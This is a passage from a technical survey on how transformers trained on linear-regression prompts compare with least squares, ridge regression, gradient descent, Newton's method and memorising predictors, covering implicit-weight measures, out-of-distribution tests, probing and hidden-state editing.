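Nearly parallel or rescaled inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a transformer fails to match least squares on them, it may follow another algorithm, or it may follow least squares only on familiar contexts. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, treat such failures as evidence that transformers do not follow least squares. They trained transformers on inputs confined to 10 of 20 dimensions and tested them on the other 10. Least squares works equally well on both sets of inputs, but the transformers did worse on the unfamiliar ones. The transformers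 also failed to match a version of least squares that discards the unfamiliar dimensions. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) makes a similar argument from unfamiliar label distributions.

This evidence rules out the claim that those transformers carry out least squares on every input. It leaves open the weaker claim that least squares describes what they do on contexts like those in training. To test the weaker claim, one can draw many contexts from the training distribution, run the candidate algorithms on them, and keep the contexts on which the candidates differ most. This requires no queries to the model, and the selection does not favour any candidate because it ignores the model's outputs. Averages over the selected contexts are not estimates of SPD or ILWD for the whole distribution, so estimating those requires a separate random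 sample.

Shifted contexts are still worth using as a second test. von Oswald and colleagues changed the range of the inputs and the scale of the true weights, and checked whether a transformer and gradient descent got worse together. A predictor that matches a candidate algorithm where it fails gives stronger evidence than one that matches it where it succeeds, because many algorithms succeed on easy contexts.

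### A candidate that is not linear

If every candidate is linear in the query, one of them will be closest even when the model is far from linear. Including a nonlinear candidate guards against this. Akyürek and colleagues used two versions of nearest neighbours, which predicts from the labels of the examples closest to the query. One averages the three nearest labels equally, and the other gives nearer examples more weight.

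The two-example context shows why the choice of measure matters. A rule that copies the label of the nearest example returns 1 if the second input is below 0.5 and 3 if it is above. On standard normal test inputs, its implicit linear weights are (0, 0.70). Their cosine with the least-squares weights is 0.894, the same as for the gradient step, so by SimW the two are equally similar to least squares. The squared weight distance is 2.68 for the nearest-example rule and 2.00 for the gradient step. SPD is 5.65 for the rule and 2.00 for the gradient step, and more than half of the 5.65 comes from the residual, which neither weight measure includes.

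A nonlinear candidate can also reduce the residual term. For every linear candidate, SPD is at least the mean square of the model's residual. If nearest neighbours had an SPD below this bound, it would be matching some of the model's nonlinear behaviour.

Some researchers combine the distances to two candidates into one number. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) defines a relative distance between a model h and two candidates G and M as

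$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right),$$

which is 0 if the model equals G and 1 if it equals M. This is convenient for tracking a model that moves from one candidate to the other, but it can make a poor match look excellent. Let G be ridge regression, M least squares and h the gradient step in the worked comparison, with ordinary Euclidean distance between weights. The relative distance is 0.02, which suggests that the model is almost exactly ridge regression. Its actual distance from ridge regression is 0.45, nearly half the distance between the two candidates. The paper plots absolute distances as well, which would reveal the problem.

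SPD should accompany any weight measure for the same reason. von Oswald and colleagues report the difference in predictions with both the cosine and the Euclidean distance between the two models' gradients with respect to the query. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which compares transformers with gradient descent on classification problems, reports the same two gradient measures and also compares the loss and the predicted probabilities. If a paper reports both SPD and ILWD for standard normal inputs, readers can subtract ILWD from SPD to see how much of the disagreement lies outside the linear summary. For other inputs, they also need E[xxᵀ].

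## Results for transformers trained on linear regression

The experiments that made implicit linear weights known used small, artificial regression problems. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers for 500,000 steps on noiseless problems in 8 dimensions, with 40 labelled pairs per context. Every coordinate of the inputs and the true weights was drawn from a standard normal distribution. They tried 1 to 16 layers, 1 to 8 attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run side by side) and hidden sizes from 16 to 1,024. The hidden size is the length of the vector that the network keeps for each position in the prompt. A network with 16 layers, 4 heads and a hidden size of 512 had the lowest loss on separate validation problems, so they used it as their main model.

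### The match with least squares

The candidates were least squares, ridge regression, two versions of nearest neighbours, a single gradient step on all the examples, and a gradient method that takes one step per example in a single pass through the context.

Of the candidates, least squares agreed most closely with the transformer. Normalised SPD and ILWD between the two were both below 0.01 for almost every context length. The other candidates agreed considerably less well, and nearest neighbours agreed least.

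Whether 0.01 is a demanding standard depends on the length of the context. For noiseless labels and standard normal true weights, the normalised squared distance between the weights of ridge regression and those of minimum-norm least squares is on average

$$\frac1d\, E\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{\lambda}{s_i+\lambda}\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the non-zero eigenvalues sᵢ of XᵀX. In 8 dimensions with λ = 1, this is about 0.003 after one example, more than 0.1 after eight, and about 0.001 after 40. A distance below 0.01 therefore can't separate least squares from this ridge regression on very short or very long contexts. It can on contexts of around eight examples, where the example inputs barely span the space and the smallest eigenvalue is usually far below 1.

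With fewer than eight examples, the transformer's predictions consistently agreed with minimum-norm least squares. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this comes from the distribution of the true weights. The examples determine only the part of w that lies in the span of their inputs. Since the true weights come from a normal distribution centred at zero, the remaining part is equally likely to point in any direction, so setting it to zero minimises the expected squared error and gives the minimum-norm solution.

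### Noise and network size

If this explanation is right, training on noisy labels should move the transformer towards the best predictor for noisy data, which is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with several values of σ² and τ² and compared each one with ridge regression at various penalties, averaging over contexts with fewer than eight examples. Each transformer was closest to ridge regression with the optimal penalty.

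They then returned to noiseless data and varied the size of the network. Among the candidates, a single gradient step was closest to the networks with 1 layer, ridge regression to those with 2 to 4 layers, and least squares to those with 8 or more. Small networks therefore don't reach the best predictor for their training data, but their predictions still resemble those of recognisable rules. Predictions shifted similarly with hidden size, and began to resemble ridge regression at 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. These hidden sizes are much smaller than in their own construction of a transformer that performs ridge regression, where the hidden size grows with the square of the dimension.

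The noise and size experiments used only SPD and did not fit implicit weights. On standard normal inputs, ILWD should rank linear candidates in the same order as SPD, but the sizes of the gaps do not carry over. Akyürek and colleagues note that even a gradient step, the best candidate for the 1-layer networks, matched them poorly in absolute terms. "Nearest to gradient descent" is therefore a weak description of these networks, and SPD alone cannot show whether their weights differed from the gradient step's or their outputs were not linear in the query.

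### Tests outside the training inputs

Hill and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with similar networks. Their transformers had 12 layers, 8 heads and a hidden size of 256, and trained for 500,000 steps on noiseless problems with 20 dimensions and 40 pairs. Tripling the number of steps made no appreciable difference. These are the transformers that trained on inputs from one 10-dimensional subspace and failed on inputs from the orthogonal subspace, even though the true weights in training came from all 20 dimensions.

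The transformers also failed on inputs from the full space. When Hill and colleagues moved the test inputs gradually from the training subspace to the orthogonal one, the error rose gradually too.

The transformers did not ignore the unfamiliar directions, probably because ignoring them would require particular parameter values that training did not favour. Every training input had a zero component along these directions, so the training loss did not depend on how the network would respond to a non-zero one.

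Hill and colleagues also tested changes of scale by multiplying all inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression hardly changed, while the error of transformers trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. The error grew much less for a transformer trained on factors of 1, 2 and 3.

The most direct challenge to Akyürek and colleagues came from tests on data like the transformer's training data. When there were too few examples to determine the weights, all the predictors had similar errors. With more examples, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. Hill and colleagues conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on this kind of data.

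### Whether the two studies conflict

Once noiseless examples span the input space, least squares is exact up to rounding error, so the error of almost any other predictor is larger by an enormous factor. The table gives normalised errors after 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. Garg and colleagues trained the transformer, and the ridge values follow from the formula above.

| Predictor | Normalised squared error |
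|---|---|
| Least squares | rounding error only |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.01 | 0.0000006 |
| Transformer | 0.0006 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 0.004 |
| Always zero | 1 |

Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 is very close to least squares by ordinary standards, but its error is many orders of magnitude larger. Hill and colleagues also found that the error of their ridge baseline was several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares. The ratio of errors therefore tests numerical precision, and a predictor can fail this test even when its weights are almost the same as those of least squares.

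*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* shows how much the two standards differ. It tested transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. The squared error levelled off near 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. This is about a million times smaller than 0.01, but gradient descent run to convergence was almost a million times more accurate than the transformers.

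In the same work, a 12-layer transformer failed in a way that limited precision does not explain. Its squared error rose by a factor of about 10⁸ when the labels were ten times larger than in training. The squared error of a rule that is linear in the labels, such as least squares or ridge regression, would rise by a factor of 100.

The failure outside the training subspace does not contradict the results of Akyürek and colleagues either, who trained and tested on the same distribution, which covers all 8 dimensions. Weights fitted on inputs from the training subspace could not have revealed such a failure, even with an R-squared of 1, because inputs that never vary in a direction cannot determine the weight in that direction.

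The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Hill and colleagues also trained a transformer on noisy labels and tested it on noiseless ones. Its errors were similar to those of ridge regression and larger than those of a transformer trained without noise. This is consistent with the noise experiment of Akyürek and colleagues.

The results of Akyürek and colleagues therefore support the claim that least squares describes a transformer's answers on contexts like those in training. Hill and colleagues' results contradict only the stronger claim that it does so on any input.

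### The number of training tasks

Akyürek and colleagues drew a new weight vector for every training context, so their networks almost never trained on the same task twice. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution before training, and every training context used one of these with new inputs and new noise. Their problems had 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, and the main network had 8 layers.

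The best predictor for such training data is dMMSE, the weighted average of the M training vectors:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

dMMSE works well on training tasks but can be badly wrong on new ones. Suppose there is one input, the only training weights are −1 and 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. If the true weight is 0.5 and the context contains one example, x = 1 with label 0.5, dMMSE gives a weight of 0.96 and ridge regression with λ = 0.25 gives 0.40. If that example appears ten times, dMMSE gives 1.00 and ridge regression gives 0.49. The extra examples move dMMSE further from the true weight because it assigns probability only to the training weights, and that probability concentrates on 1.

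With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer's error closely followed that of dMMSE. The transformer was nearly optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more vectors, it approached ridge regression much faster than dMMSE did. It did better than dMMSE on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks, even though only the training tasks counted towards its loss.

Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and showed the network more contexts per weight vector to find out where the behaviour changes. When M was small, the extra training data brought the network closer to dMMSE, as one would expect, because dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss. Above a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data brought the network closer to ridge regression instead.

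The threshold doubled each time the dimension doubled, from roughly 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. A smaller network with 4 layers had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Weight decay, which penalises large network parameters during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

Later work found the same general pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports it for linear regression and other types of tasks, under many experimental conditions. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) used noiseless labels, for which dMMSE picks the training vector that best fits the context. Transformers trained on few tasks did about as well as dMMSE, and those trained on more tasks did better.

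### Why few tasks can be enough

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that the number of training tasks matters only indirectly. In this account, a network generalises when its training tasks look like draws from a normal distribution, and a larger sample of random tasks usually looks like that.

They derived this from kernel regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of fixed functions of the whole prompt. As the training set grows, the method picks up the terms of dMMSE in order of complexity. It first learns to apply the average training task to every query. Next it learns a term that multiplies labels, example inputs and the query. If the training tasks average zero and have equal variance in all directions, and the inputs are standard normal, the prediction then uses approximately the weights

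$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

This is a single gradient descent step from zero, with the step size that gives the smallest expected error on noiseless labels. With n examples in d dimensions, it recovers on average a fraction n/(n + d + 1) of the true weights, or 64 per cent when n = 16 and d = 8. Turnbull and Simon treat it as an approximation to ridge regression, but the approximation is accurate only for long contexts. For short contexts, comparing implicit weights could distinguish the two methods.

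The gradient-step term depends only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. Later terms depend on finer features of the task distribution, such as its asymmetry and the heaviness of its tails, and shift the predictions towards the training tasks. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so these later terms vanish when the tasks are exactly normal. With a finite random sample of such tasks, they are nonzero but shrink as the sample grows.

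Turnbull and Simon tested the idea with only four three-dimensional tasks, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in all directions. A network whose internal features stayed fixed during training learned to make almost perfect predictions on new tasks from contexts of 96 examples. It had not memorised the four tasks after a billion training samples.

A further experiment used 12-layer transformers, each trained on a set of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions. The sets all had mean zero and the same covariance but differed in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on an ordinary random set then began to memorise, those trained on a set with reduced excess kurtosis did so later, and those trained on a set with no excess kurtosis stayed close to ridge regression until training ended.

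This is good evidence against a fixed minimum number of tasks, since 256 tasks is far below the threshold of about 16,000 that Raventós and colleagues found in 8 dimensions. The comparison is rough, though, because the signal in the labels has on average 4 times the variance of the noise in the set-up that Turnbull and Simon describe, compared with 32 times in the earlier experiments.

The two groups also disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues think that training approaches a different solution there. They trained small networks for up to 2 million steps. With few tasks, the networks approached ridge regression and then turned towards dMMSE, after a number of steps that grew roughly in proportion to M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. With more than about a thousand tasks, the networks kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended, instead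 of turning towards dMMSE. Turnbull and Simon regard ridge regression as a stage on the way to dMMSE, and expect every network trained on a finite set of tasks to memorise them eventually.

No finite training run can show what happens in the limit of infinite training. But both accounts imply that the same network can match ridge regression at one point in training and dMMSE at another, so anyone comparing implicit weights should report how long the network was trained.

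### The directions that training tasks cover

Training on many tasks does not help if the tasks all leave out the same directions. Hill and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the inputs covered all 20 dimensions but the true weights in training came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformers again failed on weights from the orthogonal subspace, and they failed in the same way with training subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions.

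Unlike the failure on new inputs, this one has a simple explanation. A transformer can disagree with least squares because it is more accurate. If the true weights always lie in a known subspace, the best predictor for noiseless labels projects the inputs onto that subspace and applies minimum-norm least squares there. It needs only as many examples as the subspace has dimensions, and Hill and colleagues found that the transformers' errors levelled off at about that number. With 15 examples and a 10-dimensional training subspace, this predictor is exact on familiar tasks, while ordinary minimum-norm least squares fails to recover, on average, a quarter of the true weights' squared length.

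Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved a corresponding result for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention whose prediction is

$$\hat y = x^\top A \Big(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\Big).$$

The matrix A is fixed after training. If the training weights never leave a q-dimensional subspace, the best A removes everything outside it. Suppose the true weights in a test come from another q-dimensional subspace, tilted away from the first by an angle θ. Even with unlimited examples, the expected squared error is

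$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2 .$$

The true weights have an average squared length of q, so a 30-degree tilt loses a quarter of the signal and a 90-degree tilt loses all of it. An earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), reported the same dependence on the angle for training on a single subspace.

Generalisation is better within the span of the training tasks. Kwon and colleagues also considered training weights drawn from either of two orthogonal subspaces, and tested on subspaces in between, which have probability zero under the training distribution. With long enough contexts, the error fell to the noise variance at every angle. They reproduced both this result and the result outside the span with a 6-layer GPT-2-style transformer.

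Hill and colleagues fitted implicit linear weights to a transformer from their restricted-weights experiment, using contexts with more than 20 examples. The fitted vectors had an average length of 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside it. They lie mostly inside the subspace, as the theory predicts, but their short length there is puzzling. If the true weights came from the training subspace, an accurate predictor's weights would have an average length of about 3.1 there. Hill and colleagues do not state how they drew the true weights for these contexts, and they do not report an R-squared to show how well a linear function fits the outputs.

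## Telling apart algorithms that reach the same weights

Deep transformers trained on noiseless labels come close to the least-squares weights, but several procedures produce those weights. The closed-form formula, gradient descent run from zero to convergence, and Newton's method all reach the minimum-norm solution, so ILWD and SPD between them are zero on every context. Comparing final weights therefore can't show which procedure a model runs. Yan and colleagues face the same ambiguity in kernel regression. The procedures do differ in their intermediate weights and in what the network would have to store to run them.

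### How fast each procedure converges

Write S for XᵀX. Newton's method for this problem improves an approximate inverse of S, called M, and multiplies it by Xᵀy to get weights:

$$M_0 = \alpha S, \qquad M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

The starting constant α must lie between zero and 2/s_max², where s_max is the largest eigenvalue of S. (Fu and colleagues write α at the upper limit itself, where the iteration fails along the largest direction, so a working program needs a smaller value.)

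Along a principal direction of S with eigenvalue s, let e_k be the fraction of the least-squares weight still missing after k iterations. If m_k is the eigenvalue of M_k in that direction, then e_k = 1 − s·m_k, and the update gives

$$e_{k+1} = 1 - 2 s m_k + s^2 m_k^2 = e_k^2 .$$

Each Newton iteration squares the missing fraction, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. Gradient descent on half the summed squared error, with step size η, multiplies the missing fraction by 1 − ηs at every step. The table gives the number of steps each method needs to recover 99 per cent of the weight, with η = 1/s_max and α = 1/s_max².

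| Eigenvalue relative to the largest | Gradient descent steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 23 |

Newton's method is "second-order", meaning it uses the curvature of the loss (here S) as well as its slope. One Newton iteration squares the missing fraction, while gradient descent has to double its total number of steps to do the same. So if a network advances by a constant number of Newton iterations per layer, the number of gradient steps needed to match it grows exponentially with depth.

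### Matching layers to iterations

Fu and colleagues used this difference to study the predictions available at each layer of a transformer. They trained a network with 12 layers and 8 attention heads on noiseless problems in 20 dimensions, with up to 40 examples, as Garg and colleagues had done. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network and take its hidden states after a given layer.
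2. Train a new readout for that layer, a linear function that predicts the label from the hidden state at the query's position. The original readout only works on the last layer.
3. Treat the layer and its readout as a predictor. Record its errors, and fit implicit linear weights to its outputs.
4. Run each candidate algorithm for many different numbers of steps, and find the number at which it is most similar to the layer. Fu and colleagues call this the best-matching number of steps.
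5. Repeat for every layer, and see how the best-matching number grows with depth.

Their main heatmaps show how similar the algorithms' errors are (SimE). The appendix repeats the comparison with SimW, the average cosine between implicit weight vectors, and the table below lists its best matches by SimW.

| Layer | Newton iterations | SimW with Newton | Gradient descent steps | SimW with gradient descent |
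|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.872 | 50 | 0.772 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.915 | 50 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.939 | 50 | 0.934 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.954 | 100 | 0.959 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.968 | 200 to 350 | 0.973 |
| 12 | 18 or more | 0.974 | 650 or more | 0.978 |

The matching number of Newton iterations rises by three with each layer from 3 to 7. Comparing errors gives nearly the same numbers and continues the trend to about 20 iterations at layer 9, after which both the transformer and Newton's method are close to least squares. By the same comparison, gradient descent needs about 50 steps to match layer 6, 200 to match layer 7 and 900 to match layer 9.

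From layer 6 onwards, gradient descent has a slightly higher SimW than Newton's method, so the argument for Newton's method depends on the constant advance per layer, not on the level of similarity. Implicit weights alone give only modest support for the exponential trend in gradient steps. The heatmap includes only one gradient step and multiples of 50, so the true best match for layers 3 to 5 could be well below 50. At layer 7, SimW barely changes between 100 and 1,300 steps. The errors show a clearer trend, and a separate plot with gradient steps on a logarithmic scale shows a roughly straight line.

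In the first two layers, however, the implicit weights are more informative than the errors. Layer 1 has a SimW of only 0.069 with one gradient step, and layer 2 has one of −0.002. Layer 1's SimE with the same step is 0.954, which alone would suggest that the layer had already taken that step. But two predictors whose outputs are both close to zero make nearly the same errors, whatever the directions of their weights.

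Two controls support the method. Fu and colleagues found that the best-matching steps followed a straight line when they compared Newton's method with itself, and an exponential curve when they compared it with gradient descent. The second control was an LSTM, in which a new readout on the first layer predicted as well as the whole 10-layer network. Retraining readouts therefore does not always produce the steady improvement seen across the transformer's layers.

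The readouts still leave a gap in the argument, because the next layer might not use their predictions. Each readout learns to predict the true label as well as a linear function of the hidden state can, so the transformer could store the information needed for a good prediction at layer 5 without ever computing the weights that the fit returns for that layer.

### Inputs with unequal variances

Gradient descent slows down when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number measures this imbalance as the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on ill-conditioned inputs, with a condition number of 100. The directions of high variance changed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not learn one fixed rescaling to even out the variance.

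Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer still solved the problems in 12 layers, and its last layers matched about 21 Newton iterations, the same as on ordinary inputs. When compared by implicit weights, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rose from 3 at layer 3 to 6 at layer 4, 14 at layer 6 and 20 at layer 8. The highest SimW fell to 0.935, but each layer still added about three iterations.

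This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, which would have completed only 12 of the 2,000 steps.

### Other algorithms with the same speed

Like Newton's method, BFGS converges this fast. It is a standard optimisation method that estimates the inverse curvature from successive gradients. The number of BFGS steps that best matched each transformer layer also rose linearly from layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximately implement "some second-order method".

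They also tested conjugate gradient, which chooses each search direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. Layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 best matched 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps of it, and they conclude that it converges more slowly than the transformer. The later layers are weaker evidence for this because rounding error probably slowed conjugate gradient down. In exact arithmetic, it solves any 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps, yet its similarity to the last layers was still rising slightly after 30.

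A more fundamental reply came from Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, who showed that a variant of gradient descent can converge at a second-order rate. The variant, GD++, comes from earlier work by von Oswald and colleagues. Each layer takes a gradient step and also transforms the inputs:

$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_i .$$

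This changes an eigenvalue s of S to s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.5, eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 become 0.25 and 0.09, so their ratio falls from 10 to 2.8 and the problem is better conditioned for the next gradient step. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, with suitable settings, the number of steps needed for accuracy ε grows as log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number. This is the same rate as Newton's method.

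Vladymyrov and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of the Newton-like behaviour. Fu and colleagues, in a later version of their paper, cite it as support for their claim, because GD++ approximates the inverse implicitly. The two groups agree about the speed and differ mainly over what to call the algorithm. The convergence rate can't settle that, because different calculations can produce the same rate.

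The theorem applies to transformers with linear attention and no other layers. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* cautions that results for simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers trained end to end. But the simplified models are easier to study this way because, as Vladymyrov and colleagues proved, their prediction at every layer is exactly linear in the query. Fitting implicit weights therefore recovers each layer's weight vector without a new readout.

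Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, using three layers to prepare and five to read out the answer. That construction fits only four iterations into 12 layers, whereas the trained 12-layer network advanced by about 20. The trained network must therefore use a more compact method than the one in the proof.

Network width is also evidence about which algorithm a transformer uses. In 20 dimensions, transformers with a hidden size of 32 or 64 could match least squares, and smaller ones could not. These sizes are again too small for the ridge construction of Akyürek and colleagues but compatible with the Newton construction, whose hidden size grows only in proportion to the dimension.

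Newton's method would also reach much higher final accuracy than transformers do. A network running it would keep squaring its error until it reached rounding error, but the errors of trained transformers level off well before that. This may be partly because transformers struggle with arithmetic. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers had trouble learning even to multiply two lists of numbers element by element with high precision. Fu and colleagues also found that the error falls more slowly in the last layers, and suggest that training does little to reduce it further once it is small. The comparison with Newton's method is therefore best limited to the middle layers.

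### Looking for intermediate quantities

Using 4-dimensional problems, Akyürek and colleagues searched the transformer's hidden states directly for two vectors that a regression algorithm would compute, Xᵀy and the minimum-norm least-squares weights. For each vector and each number of examples, they trained a probe on the frozen transformer to learn which prompt positions to read and how to convert the hidden states there into the target vector.

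The probes recovered Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the weight vector from around layer 12. With few examples, they read mostly from the position of the latest label. Once there were more examples than dimensions, they read about equally from all the later labels. A small neural network worked better as a probe than a linear function, so the transformer stores both vectors nonlinearly, whereas the theoretical constructions by Akyürek and colleagues store them linearly.

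A flexible probe might itself compute the target from simpler information in the hidden states. To control for this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on problems that all had the same true weight vector, so it didn't need to learn from the examples. Probes on this network were significantly worse at recovering Xᵀy. The probes' success on the original network therefore reflects something that network learned for regression, and the failure of probes on the input layer supports this conclusion.

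The order in which Xᵀy and the final weights appear does not identify the algorithm. Closed-form regression multiplies Xᵀy by an inverse, Newton's method multiplies it by M, and the first step of gradient descent from zero is a multiple of Xᵀy. All three would therefore make Xᵀy available before the final weights. Probing for M at successive iterations would distinguish the algorithms better, because gradient descent does not use that matrix.

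### Doubling the labels

As noted earlier, doubling every label doubles the weights of least squares, ridge regression and a single gradient step. The same holds for Newton's method and for any number of gradient steps from zero, because all of these algorithms have weights of the form

$$\hat w = A(X)\, y,$$

where the matrix A depends on the example inputs and on fixed settings, such as λ or the number of steps, but not on the labels. For ridge regression, A is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. For gradient descent, each step adds η(Xᵀy − S w_k), which is linear in y whenever w_k is, and the starting point w = 0 is linear in y. Doubling y therefore doubles every prediction.

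The test consists of querying the model on the same input before and after doubling the labels. It requires neither fitted weights nor access to the network's internals. If the prediction does not double, within rounding error, the model is not running any of these algorithms exactly. The test applies to gradient descent only when it starts from zero, because a non-zero starting point contributes an amount that does not double.

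Vladymyrov and colleagues describe a mechanism that would fail. They trained linear transformers on prompts with different noise levels, and found that a layer can multiply every label by a factor that depends on the labels themselves:

$$y_i \leftarrow \Big(1 + \omega \sum_j y_j^2\Big)\, y_i .$$

Suppose ω is negative and the factor is 0.9 for the original context. Doubling the labels quadruples the sum of squares, so the factor falls to 0.6 and the output grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6/0.9 ≈ 1.33 instead of 2. The prediction is still exactly linear in the query, so R-squared is 1 for both contexts and a residual plot would not show the difference. The mechanism is useful because noisier labels tend to be larger and need more shrinkage. An algorithm that fails the test can therefore be better than ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

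A model that has memorised its training tasks also fails. In the earlier example where the only training weights are −1 and 1, doubling the label of a single example from 0.5 to 1 raises the dMMSE weight only from 0.96 to 1.00.

Doubling the labels has a drawback: it makes them look as though the true weights were twice their usual length, so a failure may only show that the model is unreliable on unfamiliar contexts. That could explain the 12-layer transformer, described earlier, that failed on labels ten times larger than in training. A variant of the test stays within the training distribution. Take two label vectors, y and y′, generated from independent true weights on the same example inputs. If the true weights and any noise are normal with mean zero, (y + y′)/√2 has the same distribution as y. Every algorithm of the form A(X)y satisfies

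$$\hat w\Big(X, \frac{y + y'}{\sqrt 2}\Big) = \frac{\hat w(X, y) + \hat w(X, y')}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variant also detects conjugate gradient stopped early, which passes the doubling test. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2). After one step, conjugate gradient gives weights (1, 0) for labels 1 and 0, and (0, 0.5) for labels 0 and 1. For labels 1 and 1 it gives (0.29, 0.59) instead of the sum of those two weight vectors, (1, 0.5), because its step length depends on the labels.

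Neither version separates gradient descent from Newton's method or the closed form, because all three pass.

### Editing the hidden states

Because a probe can find a weight vector that the network never uses, some researchers also change the hidden state and observe the output. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, did this for regression with a single input, y = wx. They trained 25 small transformers with 1 to 5 layers and fitted functions that predict the hidden states from w and w². They then set the hidden states to the values these functions predict for w = 0.5, and divided the model's output by the query to find the weight it now applied.

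The edit worked in 4 of the 25 models, worked partially in 5 and failed in 16. In models that encoded w through its square, the outputs showed weights of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected if the edited representation lacked the sign. The successes are good evidence that those networks compute with a stored weight.

The failures are harder to interpret. Some of the smaller networks did not encode w at all, and Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have to. It can predict the second label as (y₁/x₁)x₂, which computes the weight first, or as (x₂/x₁)y₁, which never computes it. Fitting implicit weights to the outputs gives y₁/x₁ in both cases. Zhao warns that an edit can also fail because the replacement value is incompatible with the rest of the context, because several circuits do the same job, or because the behaviour depends on many directions in the hidden state at once.

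Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, instead transferred a hidden state between runs of a 3-layer transformer that solved 6-dimensional linear regression with up to 63 examples. They copied the hidden state at a label's position into a run that contained only a query and a placeholder. The squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, so this one vector carried much of what the network had learned from the examples. The transfer worked less well in deeper networks, possibly because they spread the information over several layers.

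*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the transferred vector acts like a single example, formed as a linear combination of the original examples, which the remaining layers then process as usual. On this view, the vector may not be a finished set of weights. Fitting implicit linear weights to the outputs after the transfer would show what function the vector produces, but it might not distinguish the two explanations, because both could give the same function.

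A sharper design puts two sources of information in conflict. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) did this with transformers that predict the next state in random sequences. It inserted the stored task information from one sequence into the processing of another, then compared the output with that of a predictor that infers the task from the first sequence but predicts from the current state of the second.

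Even networks with the same design and training may compute the answer differently. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructed a small transformer that outputs the least-squares estimate for regression on one input, and then trained networks of the same design. The constructed network does the division in the closed form with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step in transformers. One of the trained networks appears not to divide there, but its test error was still low. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* notes that gradient descent could replace the division with repeated multiplication and addition, but these two-layer networks may have too few layers to take enough gradient steps.

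None of these experiments can distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method, since either could produce a stored weight vector. Shifting the encoded weights at a middle layer might distinguish them. If the later layers run gradient descent, each step should shrink the shift by a factor of 1 − ηs along each direction. If the network has already computed its final weights in closed form, the shift should pass unchanged into the prediction. In the Newton construction of Fu and colleagues, the middle layers hold M and no weight vector, so there would be nothing to shift until the readout.

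## Replacing the linear function with a richer one

If a linear function misses much of a model's output, one can keep the method and change the functions that it fits. Choose functions φ₁, …, φₚ of the query, and fit

$$\hat y \approx \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j\, \varphi_j(x)$$

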